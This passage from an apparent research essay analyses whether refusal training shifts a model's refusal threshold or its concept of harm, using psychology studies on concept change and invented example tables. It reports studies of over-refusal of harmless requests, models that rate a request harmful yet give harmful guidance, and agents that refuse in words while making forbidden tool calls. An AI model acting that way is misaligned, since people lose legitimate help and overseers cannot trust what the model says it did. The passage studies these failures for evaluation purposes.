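Training the model on correct labels for news made its answers about chat messages worse than chance. The training seems to have changed the model's representation of the texts very little, since probes transferred between the base and trained versions with almost no loss. Instead, it changed which feature the answers relied on. A probe for news authorship, fitted before this training, predicted the trained model's answers about individual chat messages (a rank correlation of 0.68), even though the features that mark AI-written news tend to mark human-written chat.

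This suggests a possibility outside Stories A and B. The lock-picking model might represent both whether a request could get anyone hurt and whether it could get anyone seriously hurt. Relabelling borderline requests as harmless could make its verdicts and refusals depend on the second representation instead of the first. The model would then stop calling lock-picking harmful, though no score had fallen and no threshold had risen. A dispositionalist would say that the harm concept now covered fewer requests. A representationalist could say that each representation still covered the same requests as before, and that the model now used the word "harmful" for the second.

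*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training models on matched pairs of real requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful. Both requests in a pair mention the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for a cause or persuade someone. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced refusals of new harmless requests, while refusals of the harmful targets stayed high. The training may have taught the models a new distinction, or it may have caused a distinction they already represented to affect their refusals. The results cover only refusals, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

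*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides better evidence that training can change a model's disposition to refuse without changing its concept of harm, although here the models came to refuse more. The researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful queries, with responses that gave a rationale but no statement of refusal. For each version, they chose one keyword and added a refusal statement to the roughly 51 responses whose queries contained it. Each version then helped less often with harmless requests that used its keyword in an alarming-sounding way, and about as often as before with the rest. Since all five had seen the same queries and much the same rationales, a habit of refusing tied to the keyword is a simpler explanation than each version learning to regard a different word as a sign of harm. Measuring the harm signal could have confirmed this, but the experiment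 compared only responses.

No published study seems to have rewarded a model for partial help with borderline requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and then applied a frozen harm probe to those requests.

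## What would show that the extension of a concept has moved

Suppose a developer rewards the lock-picking model for helping with borderline requests, and the model then stops calling lock-picking guides harmful. It also stops flagging them and warning about them, so a higher refusal threshold can't be the whole explanation. The harm concept seems to cover fewer things than before, but four different changes could have this result:

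- A new concept: the model now uses "harmful" for something else, such as acts meant to hurt someone.
- A new boundary: the model judges requests by the same standard, but an act has to do more damage to count as harmful.
- New beliefs: the standard and the boundary are the same, but the model has learned that lock-picking guides rarely lead to burglary.
- Lost resolution: the model no longer distinguishes well between similar requests, so its verdicts on borderline ones have become erratic.

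From the outside, Story B looks like a new boundary because all the scores fall together, including the score for a cruel nickname, which a new belief about burglars would not lower.

### Telling the four changes apart

Suppose the probability that the model calls request x harmful is σ(a(h(x) − b)), where h(x) is the request's harm score, b is the boundary, and a is how sharply the model distinguishes requests on either side of it. Before the training, a is 2 and b is 4. A new boundary raises b to 6, and lost resolution reduces a to 0.5. New beliefs lower the score of lock-picking from 5 to 3. The new concept, which concerns intentions, also lowers the score of lock-picking from 5 to 3, and it raises the score of the nickname from 3 to 5.

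| Request | Before | New concept | New boundary | New beliefs | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a burglary of a particular house | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Explain how to pick a lock | 88% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 62% |
| Explain how to pick a lock, given that one reader in ten will commit a burglary | 88% | 12% | 12% | 88% | 62% |
| Invent a cruel nickname for a classmate | 12% | 88% | 0% | 12% | 38% |
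| Explain how the pins in a lock work | 2% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 27% |

The plain question about lock-picking can't distinguish between the first three changes. Researchers can test for new beliefs by stating the consequences in the request. Suppose the model used to predict that one reader in ten would commit a burglary, and now predicts fewer. Stating the old figure restores the old estimate, and with it the old verdict. The stated figure has to match the model's estimate before training, because a different figure would have changed the earlier verdict too. The model also has to accept the figure, which researchers can check by asking how many burglaries it predicts.

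Clear cases help distinguish lost resolution from a higher boundary. A higher boundary makes the model less likely to call each request harmful, whereas lost resolution moves that probability towards 50%, so the model calls the burglary plan harmful less often and the question about pins harmful more often. The small losses of separation that Cao and colleagues found on unfamiliar requests could reflect lost resolution.

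To tell a new concept from a new boundary, researchers can look at the order of the requests, much as in the nested-sets test for refusals. Moving the boundary leaves the order alone, but under the new concept the nickname overtakes lock-picking. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, use a statistical model built on this idea. Two people may disagree about whether testing video games is a profession because one thinks professions must provide an income and the other thinks they must take effort. Or both may require effort but differ over how much. In the model, the probability that person c counts item i as a member of a category is

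P = σ(βᵢ − θ_c)

where βᵢ is how well the item meets the standard and θ_c is the person's threshold. If two groups differ only in their thresholds, people with the same threshold should be equally likely to accept any given item, whichever group they belong to. If they aren't, the item's position differs between the groups. Among 1,868 adults who judged items in eight categories, older people had lower thresholds than younger people, and the two groups also placed some items differently.

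Verheyen and colleagues use "criteria difference" both for a switch from effort to income as the criterion and for a new opinion about how much effort one job takes. A changed order therefore doesn't show whether the concept or the model's beliefs changed. Lock-picking could also fall below the nickname because the model expects fewer burglaries. To help tell these apart, researchers could describe matched pairs of acts with the same stated consequences, where only one act is meant to hurt. If the original model condemned both acts and the retrained model condemns only the one meant to hurt, the standard has changed.

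Some new concepts rank cases in the same order as the old one. A model that now uses "harmful" to mean "seriously harmful" gives the same verdicts as one that keeps the old concept but sets a higher boundary, and it may not matter which description we choose.

### When blue dots become rare

People's judgments of borderline cases can change when the mix of cases they see changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue. The students pressed one key for "blue" and another for "not blue". At first, half the dots came from the bluer half of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps, reaching 6% by the 351st dot. By the end, these students called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students whose mix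 of dots stayed the same did not change.

The effect can be large. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 60 younger and 60 older adults. Among the younger adults who saw blue dots become rare, the share who judged a dot about a third of the way along the range to be blue rose from 19% at the start to 73% at the end. Among the older adults, it rose from 30% to 58%.

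Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the change. Telling students in advance that blue dots would become less common did not change the overall result. In a study of 91 students, the researchers asked some to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again, and offered some of these students a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent participants. The effect remained in both groups. On the study's statistical measure, it was about 30% smaller with the instruction and bonus than with neither, but larger with the instruction alone. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one, and making blue dots more common had the opposite effect.

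The researchers found the same pattern with faces and with ethics. In a study of 48 students, those who saw fewer threatening faces over time began to judge more of the neutral-looking faces to be threats. Another 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. For some of the students, clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, and these students came to reject more of the ambiguous ones.

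Two of the four changes are easy to rule out for the dots. The students could see each dot's colour, so they didn't have to estimate any hidden consequences. Their answers shifted in the middle of the range but stayed much the same at the extremes, which fits a moved boundary rather than lost resolution.

The ethics experiment is harder to interpret. The students may have changed their minds about how much the itching would bother people. They also answered "approve" or "reject", which is closer to complying or refusing than to saying whether something is unethical, so they may have become more willing to reject proposals without considering more of them unethical, as in Story A but in the opposite direction.

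In a later experiment, reported in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024), 138 students judged directly whether each of 240 statements described part of a mental illness. When statements about severe symptoms became rare, students were more likely to answer yes. The effect was small, and the researchers estimated that a study of this size would detect it only about 65% of the time, so the result needs replication.

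### Concept change or criterion change

In other experiments, people become less willing to report things that are rare. Someone who checks luggage for weapons, for example, misses more of them when few bags contain one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They showed people 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and in both sets the share of bluer dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Once blue dots were rare, the 51 people in the analysis started calling more dots blue when they got no feedback, and fewer when they did.

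The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep answering "not blue", suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback, in their view, see that most of their mistakes are false alarms, because most dots aren't blue, and become stricter. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, also found that feedback made people stricter. Without feedback they became more lenient, but only if they hadn't just done the version with feedback.

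Lyu and colleagues describe both results as shifts of criterion, because c changed while d′ stayed largely the same. The 2018 paper calls the result without feedback a change of concept, although David Levari co-wrote both papers. Part of the disagreement is about the correct answers needed to calculate d′ and c. The 2018 paper doesn't calculate either, on the grounds that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer. The 2021 paper calculates both by counting every dot in the bluer half of the range as blue. Once researchers fix the correct answers this way, anyone who starts calling more dots blue has a lower c, whatever the reason. As with the visual illusions that Witt and colleagues studied, c can't show whether the dots looked bluer or the cut-off moved.

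Theories of the effect disagree on this point. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss range–frequency theory, in which a judgement depends partly on where a thing lies between the extremes and partly on how it ranks among the things one has seen. For example, suppose the two parts have equal weight and a dot is 45% of the way from purple to blue. When all colours are equally common, the dot is bluer than 45% of the others, so its value is 0.45, just below a cut-off of 0.5. When 94% of dots come from the purple half, it is bluer than 0.94 × 0.9, or about 85%, of the others. Its value rises to about 0.65, so it now counts as blue although the cut-off hasn't moved. This is like Story B in reverse. Criterion-setting theory instead explains such shifts by a change in the cut-off.

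Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, found that both theories could predict the size of the effect and how it developed over time. A task in which people judged how similar colours were, without being asked which were blue, was more informative. These judgements also depended on whether one category made up 90% of the colours. This suggests that seeing many colours of one kind changes more than people's readiness to say "blue", but it doesn't show that the same change produced the original effect.

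The effect may also come from what people have just seen rather than from any lasting change. In a model by Robert Wilson, which Devine and colleagues applied to their data, each answer depends on the current dot, recent dots and recent answers. A run of purple dots makes "blue" more likely next time, but people also tend to repeat their recent answers, which makes it less likely. Older adults repeated their answers more in the dot task, which may explain why they changed less. A researcher can check for such temporary influences on a language model by asking about each request in a fresh conversation. Any difference that remains between the original and retrained models must then come from the weights.

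Feedback also matters when people search for rare objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target, especially with feedback after each trial, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Without feedback, several search experiments found no shift in either direction. However, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found more false alarms among 98 people who searched for a letter.

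People also differ in how much their judgements shift. Ammalainen and Eppinger's *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reports an experiment with 81 participants in which those who were more confident before the target shapes became rare made fewer false alarms afterwards. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which young men's judgements of body size shifted when muscular bodies became rarer or more common, but not when thin ones did.

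Neural networks may not respond as people do when a category becomes rare. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small recurrent network on labelled examples, then tested it on a mixture in which one category was rare. It recognised all the members of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. People without feedback show the opposite pattern. The network was far simpler than a language model, but refusal training also supplies labels. If refusal training works in a similar way, making harmful examples rarer in training would lead a model to count fewer things as harmful.

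### Concept creep

Words for harm have also changed over decades. In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists' concepts of abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma had expanded. He called this concept creep. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* explains his distinction between vertical creep, which adds milder cases, and horizontal creep, which adds new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against someone less powerful. Its meaning later expanded vertically to include single or unintentional acts, and horizontally to include social exclusion and behavior in offices and online.

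A model that stops calling lock-picking guides harmful has narrowed its concept of harm. Haslam's definition of concept creep excludes this kind of change, which *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* calls deflation or contraction. That study looks for shifts of meaning in historical texts. Researchers can also compare living people with the scale from *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, which measures how broadly individuals apply harm-related concepts.

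Texts can show that a word has come to cover more cases, but rarely show which of the four changes is responsible. People may call exclusion "bullying" because they have lowered the boundary, or because they have learned that exclusion hurts children more than they thought. Levari and colleagues suggest that the effect they found contributes to concept creep, since milder aggression may look worse as severe aggression becomes less common. But their participants made between 240 and 1,000 judgements in one session, whereas a word's history involves new evidence, laws and political campaigns.

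Some critics doubt that concept creep is a change of meaning. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, defines conceptual inflation as a change in practice, in which people use a term to point out problems in more cases and accept it when others do. This definition leaves open what has happened to the term's meaning. "Racism", for example, once referred mainly to the belief that some races are naturally superior. Many people now also use it for processes that unintentionally exclude a group. This could mean that the word now expresses a new concept or that the old concept covers more cases.

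Another complaint is that broad terms hide important differences, which amounts to saying that creep causes lost resolution. Kitsik replies, drawing on work by Shen-yi Liao and Nat Hansen, that speakers can still say "slightly racist" or "workplace harassment". If people who use a word broadly can still rank the cases it covers, they have widened the boundary without losing resolution. Kitsik thinks the real dispute is about which problems should get a community's attention. (The Harm Concept Breadth Scale paper describes a similar political divide, in which the left tends to see growing concern about harm as moral progress and the right tends to see it as over-sensitivity.)

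### What each view would accept

A dispositionalist who considers many responses would accept that the extension has moved if the model's verdicts, flags, warnings and explanations about lock-picking all changed and stayed changed across conversations. A change in the model's beliefs would be enough, because the model would then treat lock-picking guides as harmless. The dispositionalist would add that part of the old pattern survives, since the model would still be disposed to call the guides harmful if told that one reader in ten will commit a burglary. After a loss of resolution, lock-picking might be an in-between case.

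For a functionalist, the extension of a concept can move only if the state keeps the links that define it. If "harmful" no longer led the model to infer that someone was likely to be worse off, the model would have a different concept. If the links were intact but fewer requests activated the state, the model would be applying the same concept to fewer things. Whether the extension itself had moved would depend on what fixes the concept's reference. On Peacocke's theory, the concept would still cover lock-picking guides as long as they left people worse off, whatever the model now believed about burglars.

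Representationalists would want to measure the model's internal state for harm as well as its verdicts. Those who think a state's content depends on its present correlations would accept any lasting change in the set of requests that activate it as evidence that the extension has moved. Those who think content depends on what the state was selected to do would also ask what the training rewarded. Training on labels that apply a stricter standard of harm could give the state a new function, while training on accurate crime statistics would more likely help it perform its old function better.

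Quine would question the distinction between a new concept and new beliefs, because a translator can often explain the same verdicts either way. Telling the model the consequences can make one of those explanations harder to defend. If the model returns to its old verdict when it reads that one reader in ten will commit a burglary, a translator who insists that "harmful" has changed its meaning must also explain why this sentence changes it back. Someone who thinks there is no further fact about meaning can still accept the test result, and a developer can use it to decide how to correct the model. Evidence about burglaries might correct a model whose beliefs have changed, but it would do little for one that expects just as many burglaries as before and no longer considers that enough to call the text harmful.

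## Comparing several tasks to find out what has changed

Stating the number of burglaries in a request tests one explanation of a changed verdict. To test several explanations at once, researchers can use cross-task triangulation, which means testing one claim about a concept with several tasks that use the concept but differ in their sources of error. At least six tasks use a model's harm concept:

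- refusing or answering a request
- classifying the request as harmful or harmless
- rating how severe the harm would be
- choosing the more harmful of two requests
- judging whether another assistant should have refused
- predicting who would be hurt, and how many

A refusal depends on the refusal threshold as well as the harm score, but choosing the worse of two requests doesn't require a threshold. A model that favours the word "No" will give misleading answers to yes-or-no questions, but this habit shouldn't affect its estimate of the number of victims. (A frozen harm probe can serve as a seventh measure.)

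### Converging operations and the matrix

In 1956 the psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen argued that because perception is an unobservable process between a stimulus and a response, researchers should use several different procedures, which they called converging operations, to identify it. *The Many Faces of Garner Interference* (Burns, 2014) explains how Garner later used this method to study how features combine in perception. The brightness and saturation of a colour patch seem to merge, whereas the shape and number of figures on a card seem to stay separate. Early researchers inferred merging from people's similarity judgements and then used merging to explain the same judgements, which was circular. Inferring a model's harm concept from its refusals and then using the concept to explain those refusals would be circular in the same way.

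Garner and Gary Felfoldy avoided the circular reasoning in 1970 by adding two tests. If brightness and saturation merge, people should sort patches by brightness faster when saturation varies in step with brightness, and more slowly when it varies independently.

Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, applied the method to a problem much like refusals. People sometimes fail to report an emotionally charged word shown only briefly, and they may not have perceived it or may be reluctant to say it. The paper discusses experiments meant to establish a real failure of perception. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, recommend the same strategy for studying infants, who can't say what they perceive. Language models, unlike infants, readily answer questions about harm, but the training that changed their refusals may also have changed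 those answers.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a procedure. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ. They should also agree better than measures of different traits do, so a test can fail because it correlates too well with a test of something else.

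One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, but 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty. The ratings apparently reflected the method much more than courtesy itself, perhaps because classmates gave higher ratings on both traits to children they liked.

For a language model, the traits could be "harmful" and "disallowed", and the methods could be yes-or-no questions and numerical ratings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that answers to "Is this harmful?" correlate 0.4 with ratings of harm but 0.8 with answers to "Does the policy forbid this?" The yes-or-no answers would then be poor evidence about harm in particular.

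Campbell and Fiske also distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. Cao and colleagues had two language models judge whether answers complied with harmful requests. The judges agreed on 98.7% of one set of 32,256 answers. That is good evidence of reliability, but both judges used the same instructions, so they could share a mistake about what counts as compliance.

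The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that, strictly speaking, different sets of operations define different concepts. If so, a refusal test and a questionnaire would measure two different harm concepts, and a discrepancy between their results would need no explanation. But *Operationism again* describes an argument that psychologists misread Bridgman when they took a single operation to be enough to define a concept.

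### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a retrained model refuses requests to explain lock-picking less often than before. It may have a higher threshold for refusing (Story A), a different boundary for what counts as harmful (Story B) or new beliefs about burglary, or it may give more weight to the user's benefit. If its verdicts on whether the requests are harmful have changed too, it may simply have become more likely to answer "No" to any question.

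The table shows how each change would affect the responses to lock-picking, assuming that every task uses the same harm score.

| Task | Raised threshold | Moved boundary | New factual beliefs | More weight on benefit | Preference for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | less often | less often | less often | less often | no change |
| "Is it harmful?" | no change | fewer "Yes" | fewer "Yes" | no change | fewer "Yes" |
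| "Is it harmless?" | no change | more "Yes" | more "Yes" | no change | fewer "Yes" |
| Rate its severity | no change | lower | lower | no change | no change |
| Choose the worse of two requests | no change | no change | chosen less often | no change | no change |
| "Should another assistant have refused?" | no change | fewer "Yes" | fewer "Yes" | fewer "Yes" | fewer "Yes" |
| Predict the number of burglaries | no change | no change | lower | no change | no change |

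No two columns are the same, although several agree on any one task. A raised threshold and a greater weight on benefit differ only when the model judges another assistant, and this difference disappears if the model applies its new threshold to other assistants too. To tell them apart, researchers can also compare requests that are equally harmful but offer different benefits, since a greater weight on benefit should reduce refusals most where the user has most to gain.

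Story C, in which every cut-off rises, would look just like a moved boundary here, because the cut-offs between severity ratings would rise too. If the model calls fewer things harmful but gives the same severity ratings, it may have changed only how severe something must be before it uses the word "harmful".

### Twenty requests before and after training

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers choose ten borderline requests and ten controls, five clearly harmful and five clearly harmless. Before and after training, they give the model each request 20 times, and separately ask it 20 times whether the request is harmful. They also ask it to rate the severity from 0 to 10 and to estimate how many of every 100 people who receive the answer would use it to hurt someone. Each question starts a new conversation.

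| Request | Refusals out of 20 | "Harmful" verdicts out of 20 | Severity | Predicted misusers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a front-door lock | 15 → 1 | 15 → 5 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 10 → 4 |
| Open a car without its key | 16 → 1 | 16 → 6 | 5.2 → 3.2 | 11 → 5 |
| Copy a key from a photograph | 16 → 2 | 16 → 8 | 5.5 → 3.5 | 12 → 6 |
| Switch off a cheap burglar alarm | 17 → 2 | 17 → 9 | 5.8 → 3.8 | 13 → 7 |
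| Write a fake scam email for staff training | 14 → 5 | 14 → 14 | 4.8 → 4.8 | 9 → 9 |
| Find a stranger's home address | 17 → 8 | 16 → 17 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 13 → 13 |
| Track a phone without its owner knowing | 16 → 8 | 17 → 16 | 5.5 → 5.5 | 12 → 12 |
| Explain how shoplifters avoid notice | 13 → 4 | 13 → 13 | 4.6 → 4.6 | 8 → 8 |
| Explain how pickpockets distract people | 12 → 3 | 12 → 12 | 4.4 → 4.4 | 7 → 7 |
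| Explain how forgers make paper look old | 12 → 4 | 12 → 12 | 4.5 → 4.5 | 7 → 7 |
| Average of five clearly harmful controls | 20 → 19 | 20 → 20 | 9.0 → 9.0 | 60 → 60 |
| Average of five clearly harmless controls | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0 → 0 |

Across the ten borderline requests, the refusal rate fell from 74% to 19%, and the share of "harmful" verdicts fell from 74% to 56%. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that the threshold had risen a lot and the boundary had moved a little.

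Broken down by request, however, the net fall in "harmful" verdicts comes entirely from the four requests about locks and alarms. The model's estimate of how many people would misuse those answers also fell, so its beliefs about this kind of theft have probably changed. For the other six requests, only the refusals fell, which points to a higher threshold for refusing or a greater weight on benefit. A uniform fall in the harm scores would also have lowered the severity ratings of the controls, but those stayed at 9 and 1.

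The sizes of the changes fit this explanation too. The log-odds of refusing the six other requests fell by about 1.9, as the refusal rate went from 70% to 27%. The log-odds of a "harmful" verdict on the four requests about locks and alarms fell by about 2.0, as the rate went from 80% to 35%. If both changes affected refusals of those four requests, the log-odds of refusal should have fallen by about 3.9, the sum of these two drops. They fell by about that much, as the refusal rate went from 80% to 7.5%.

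With 20 attempts before and 20 after, a difference of about three answers in the table can easily come from chance. The drops of between 8 and 10 "harmful" verdicts are well beyond that, but the changes from 16 to 17 and from 17 to 16 are not evidence of a real change.

### A scale of evidence that every model shares

Harm has no agreed scale, so it is hard to compare how readily different models respond. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) built such a scale for a different judgement, whether an action is warranted. Their study covers everyday physical problems, not harmful requests. A typical question is whether using a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room.

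Each situation has a number *v* for how far it is from normal and in which direction. A tool adds *m* to that number. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the situation to normal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has v = −2, and a humidifier has m = 2, so ΔU is 2 − 0 = 2. In a dangerously wet room, where v = 3, the same humidifier gives ΔU = 3 − 5 = −2. The correct answer is "Yes" whenever ΔU is above 0. Language models supplied the facts about the tools, but a rule computed every score and answer, so a ΔU of zero means the same thing for every model tested. The statistic c has no such fixed reference point, because it depends on the mix of cases in the test set.

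Dong and colleagues then fitted this curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

Here *a* measures sensitivity, and τ is the amount of evidence at which the model outputs "Yes" half the time. A positive τ means that it outputs "Yes" less often than the rule warrants. The researchers could estimate τ well for 21 models, and it was positive for 18 of them.

The models responded to whether a tool would help, but hardly at all to how much. The median rate of "Yes" answers was 43% when ΔU was 1 and 46% when it was 3. Nine of the 21 models never reached 50% "Yes" answers at any score, so their τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of τ. Like c, τ can't show whether a model demands more evidence or underestimates the evidence it has.

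A positive τ can also come from a liking for the word "No". To check, the researchers reversed the question and asked, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant acting. They converted the answers back into decisions to act or not. If τ_d is the model's threshold for evidence and b its preference for "No", then

τ (usual question) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed question) = τ_d − b

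Suppose the readings are +3.5 and −2.5. Half their sum gives a threshold of 0.5, and half their difference gives a preference of 3. Qwen3.5-9B came close to these invented figures, with a threshold of 0.32 and a preference of 3.04. It had looked very cautious, but nearly all of its caution was a tendency to say "No" to either question. The same was true of three more of the 16 models tested. The other 12 were still cautious after the researchers removed this preference.

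The method also works for harm, even without a rule that computes the evidence. Researchers can ask "Is this harmful?" and "Is this harmless?" and compare the log-odds that the model judges the request harmful. Suppose that before training, the model answers "Yes" to the first question 73% of the time and "No" to the second 73% of the time, so both log-odds are 1. After training, it answers "Yes" to the first 27% of the time (log-odds of −1) and "No" to the second 95% of the time (log-odds of 3). The average is still 1, so if training made the model favour "No" equally on both questions, its judgement of harm hasn't changed.

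### Moving the readiness to act

Dong and colleagues also steered models, using a probe fitted to each model's own "Yes" and "No" answers about tools. They added the probe's direction to the model's activations during a different test, in which the model had to decide whether a user's request called for a software tool. Steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and lowered its c from 0.39 to −0.13. The model made more necessary calls but also more unnecessary ones, and its overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points.

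The direction was more specific in some models than in others. Steering made 11 of 16 models significantly more ready to act. Only four of those 11 also responded steadily as the steering grew stronger and passed the checks against random directions and against known directions for refusal, flattery and engagement.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained four models to imitate their own steered versions, which put the change into the weights. They again tested the models with reversed questions. After training, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often when "Yes" meant acting, but 11 points less often when "No" did. About 20 points of the 30-point increase therefore came from a preference for "Yes", and about 9 from a greater readiness to act.

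Preferences for words can also affect what a model does. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to imitate a version that only favoured "Yes". This copy became more likely to call tools on two tests where "Yes" was not a possible answer. The increase was half to three quarters as large as in the copy that imitated the steered version. The last column of the prediction table may therefore be too simple, because training a model on yes-or-no questions could change its refusals as well as its verdicts.

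Models with high sensitivity on the tool questions also tended to have high sensitivity on three of four outside tests, with correlations of about 0.7. Their readiness to act carried over much less well. The correlation between τ and c was close to zero on two of the outside tests and weak on a third, and on the fourth it depended on three models. Yet when training made a model readier to act on the tool questions, c moved in the same direction on every outside test the researchers could score. A model's level of caution on one task may therefore be a poor guide to its level on another, even when the two change together. For harm, it seems safer to compare a model's results on each task before and after training, as in the invented example, than to compare refusal rates with severity ratings.

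The answers available to a model also affect its c. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on the same outside test of tool calls. Its c was −1.15 when it judged a single statement, but 0.02 when it could choose between calling a tool, asking a question and declining. A model that can only refuse or comply may likewise look more or less strict than one that can also give a safe partial answer.

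### Models that judge one way and act another

Several recent studies compare models' judgements of harm with their behaviour. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counted the cases in which a model scored at least 4 out of 5 for recognising a harm but also at least 3 out of 5 for giving harmful guidance. This happened in 4% of cases about trafficking, 14% about elections, 39% about labour and 79% about surveillance.

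These figures are strong evidence that what a model judges harmful differs from what it refuses. They don't show why the two differ so much more for surveillance than for trafficking. The models may have a higher refusal threshold for surveillance, or they may judge more of its uses legitimate. The wording may also matter, since the requests for guidance presented the task as operational. Because the study compares topics rather than versions of a model, it can't show whether training widened the gap.

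*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compared models before and after two kinds of further training, both of which made them comply more. The models' explicit judgements of harm survived one kind but collapsed under the other. The first result is what we would expect if training had raised the threshold for refusing. The second could mean that the boundary between what the models count as harmful and harmless moved, or that training disrupted their ability to give a considered judgement at all.

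Researchers can also ask a model to predict its own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), a model reads a request, predicts whether it will refuse, states its confidence and rates the harm from 1 to 5. It then receives the same request in a fresh conversation, where it can't see its prediction. The test has 300 requests on ten topics, 100 of them borderline, and two paraphrases of each request.

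Using this design before and after training would help to distinguish changes in refusal that the model can predict from those it can't. If the harm ratings stayed the same while both predicted and actual refusals fell, a higher threshold for refusing would be a natural explanation. If only actual refusals fell, the model's predictions of its own behavior would be out of date. One weakness is that the model gives its prediction and its harm rating together, so it may base one on the other. Asking for them in separate conversations would make them more independent.

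Even two measures of refusal can disagree. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested models that could use software tools, and found that they sometimes refused a harmful request in their text while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls. This still happened 219 times across six models when the system prompt stressed safety. In 167 of those cases the model made exactly one forbidden call, which makes exploration an unlikely explanation. A developer who measured only the text would count these cases as refusals. It may be better to treat refusing in words and holding back from acting as separate dispositions, and to test for a change in each.

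### When agreement misleads

Agreement between tasks is strong evidence only if the tasks could have gone wrong separately. Campbell and Fiske compare this to a historian's sources, which count for more when they are independent. A model's refusals, verdicts and severity ratings may all come from the same post-training. If developers reward a model for helping with lock-picking and for explaining that lock-picking is harmless, the two responses will change together even if they don't depend on a single harm score.

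Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree and would accept evidence that measures of one trait agree more than their shared method can explain. Testing a model this way means including tasks its training didn't reward. Predicting burglaries or choosing the worse of two unfamiliar requests would be better choices than another yes-or-no question about harm.

Another lesson from the history of Garner's tests is that several tests can agree because they share a design flaw. Burns reviews models in which brightness and saturation do not interact but which still produce the results that are supposed to show merging. The standard procedure also adds irrelevant variation and increases the number of different patches at the same time, so either change could slow people down.

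Refusals can also affect the judging tasks. A model may decline to rate a request, and if researchers count this as a verdict of "harmful", later training that reduces refusals will seem to have moved the model's boundary between harmful and harmless. Recording declined judgements separately avoids that mistake. It doesn't help if the model has learned to call something harmful as a polite way of declining, or harmless to justify help it was going to give anyway. To detect that, researchers need a task in which judging something harmful is a reason to accept it, such as collecting test attacks.

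When tasks give conflicting results, no general rule determines how much weight each deserves. Campbell and Fiske write that disagreement between two measures could mean that neither measures the trait, that one of them measures something else, or that the trait is not a single thing. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, written after more than six decades of work on their approach, still reports ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods and no consensus on which statistical models to use. For harm, the weighting also depends on what a concept is. If severity ratings fall while a frozen probe gives the same reading, a representationalist may trust the probe, while a dispositionalist will probably describe the model as an in-between case.

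A result can also seem specific to one explanation when another would produce it too. Psychologists have proposed behavioural signs that something has changed what people perceive and not just how they decide. Chen and Rahnev, in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, tested two of these signs in a task where perception could not be responsible. In three experiments, 85 people saw clearly displayed numbers and judged which of two sources each number came from. Each source's numbers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, centred on 120 for one source and 140 for the other. Before each number, a cue indicated that one source was more likely or would earn a larger reward.

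One supposed sign of a perceptual change is a shift in the point at which people are least confident. Without a helpful cue, that point should be 130, midway between the sources. But suppose the cue makes the higher source three times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the two sources are then equally probable at a number *x* where

(x − 130)/20 + ln 3 = 0

This gives x ≈ 108. Someone who uses the cue sensibly will be least confident at this number, even though the cue doesn't change how the number looks. In the second experiment, confidence was indeed lowest at about 112 when the cue favoured the higher source and 136 when it favoured the lower one.

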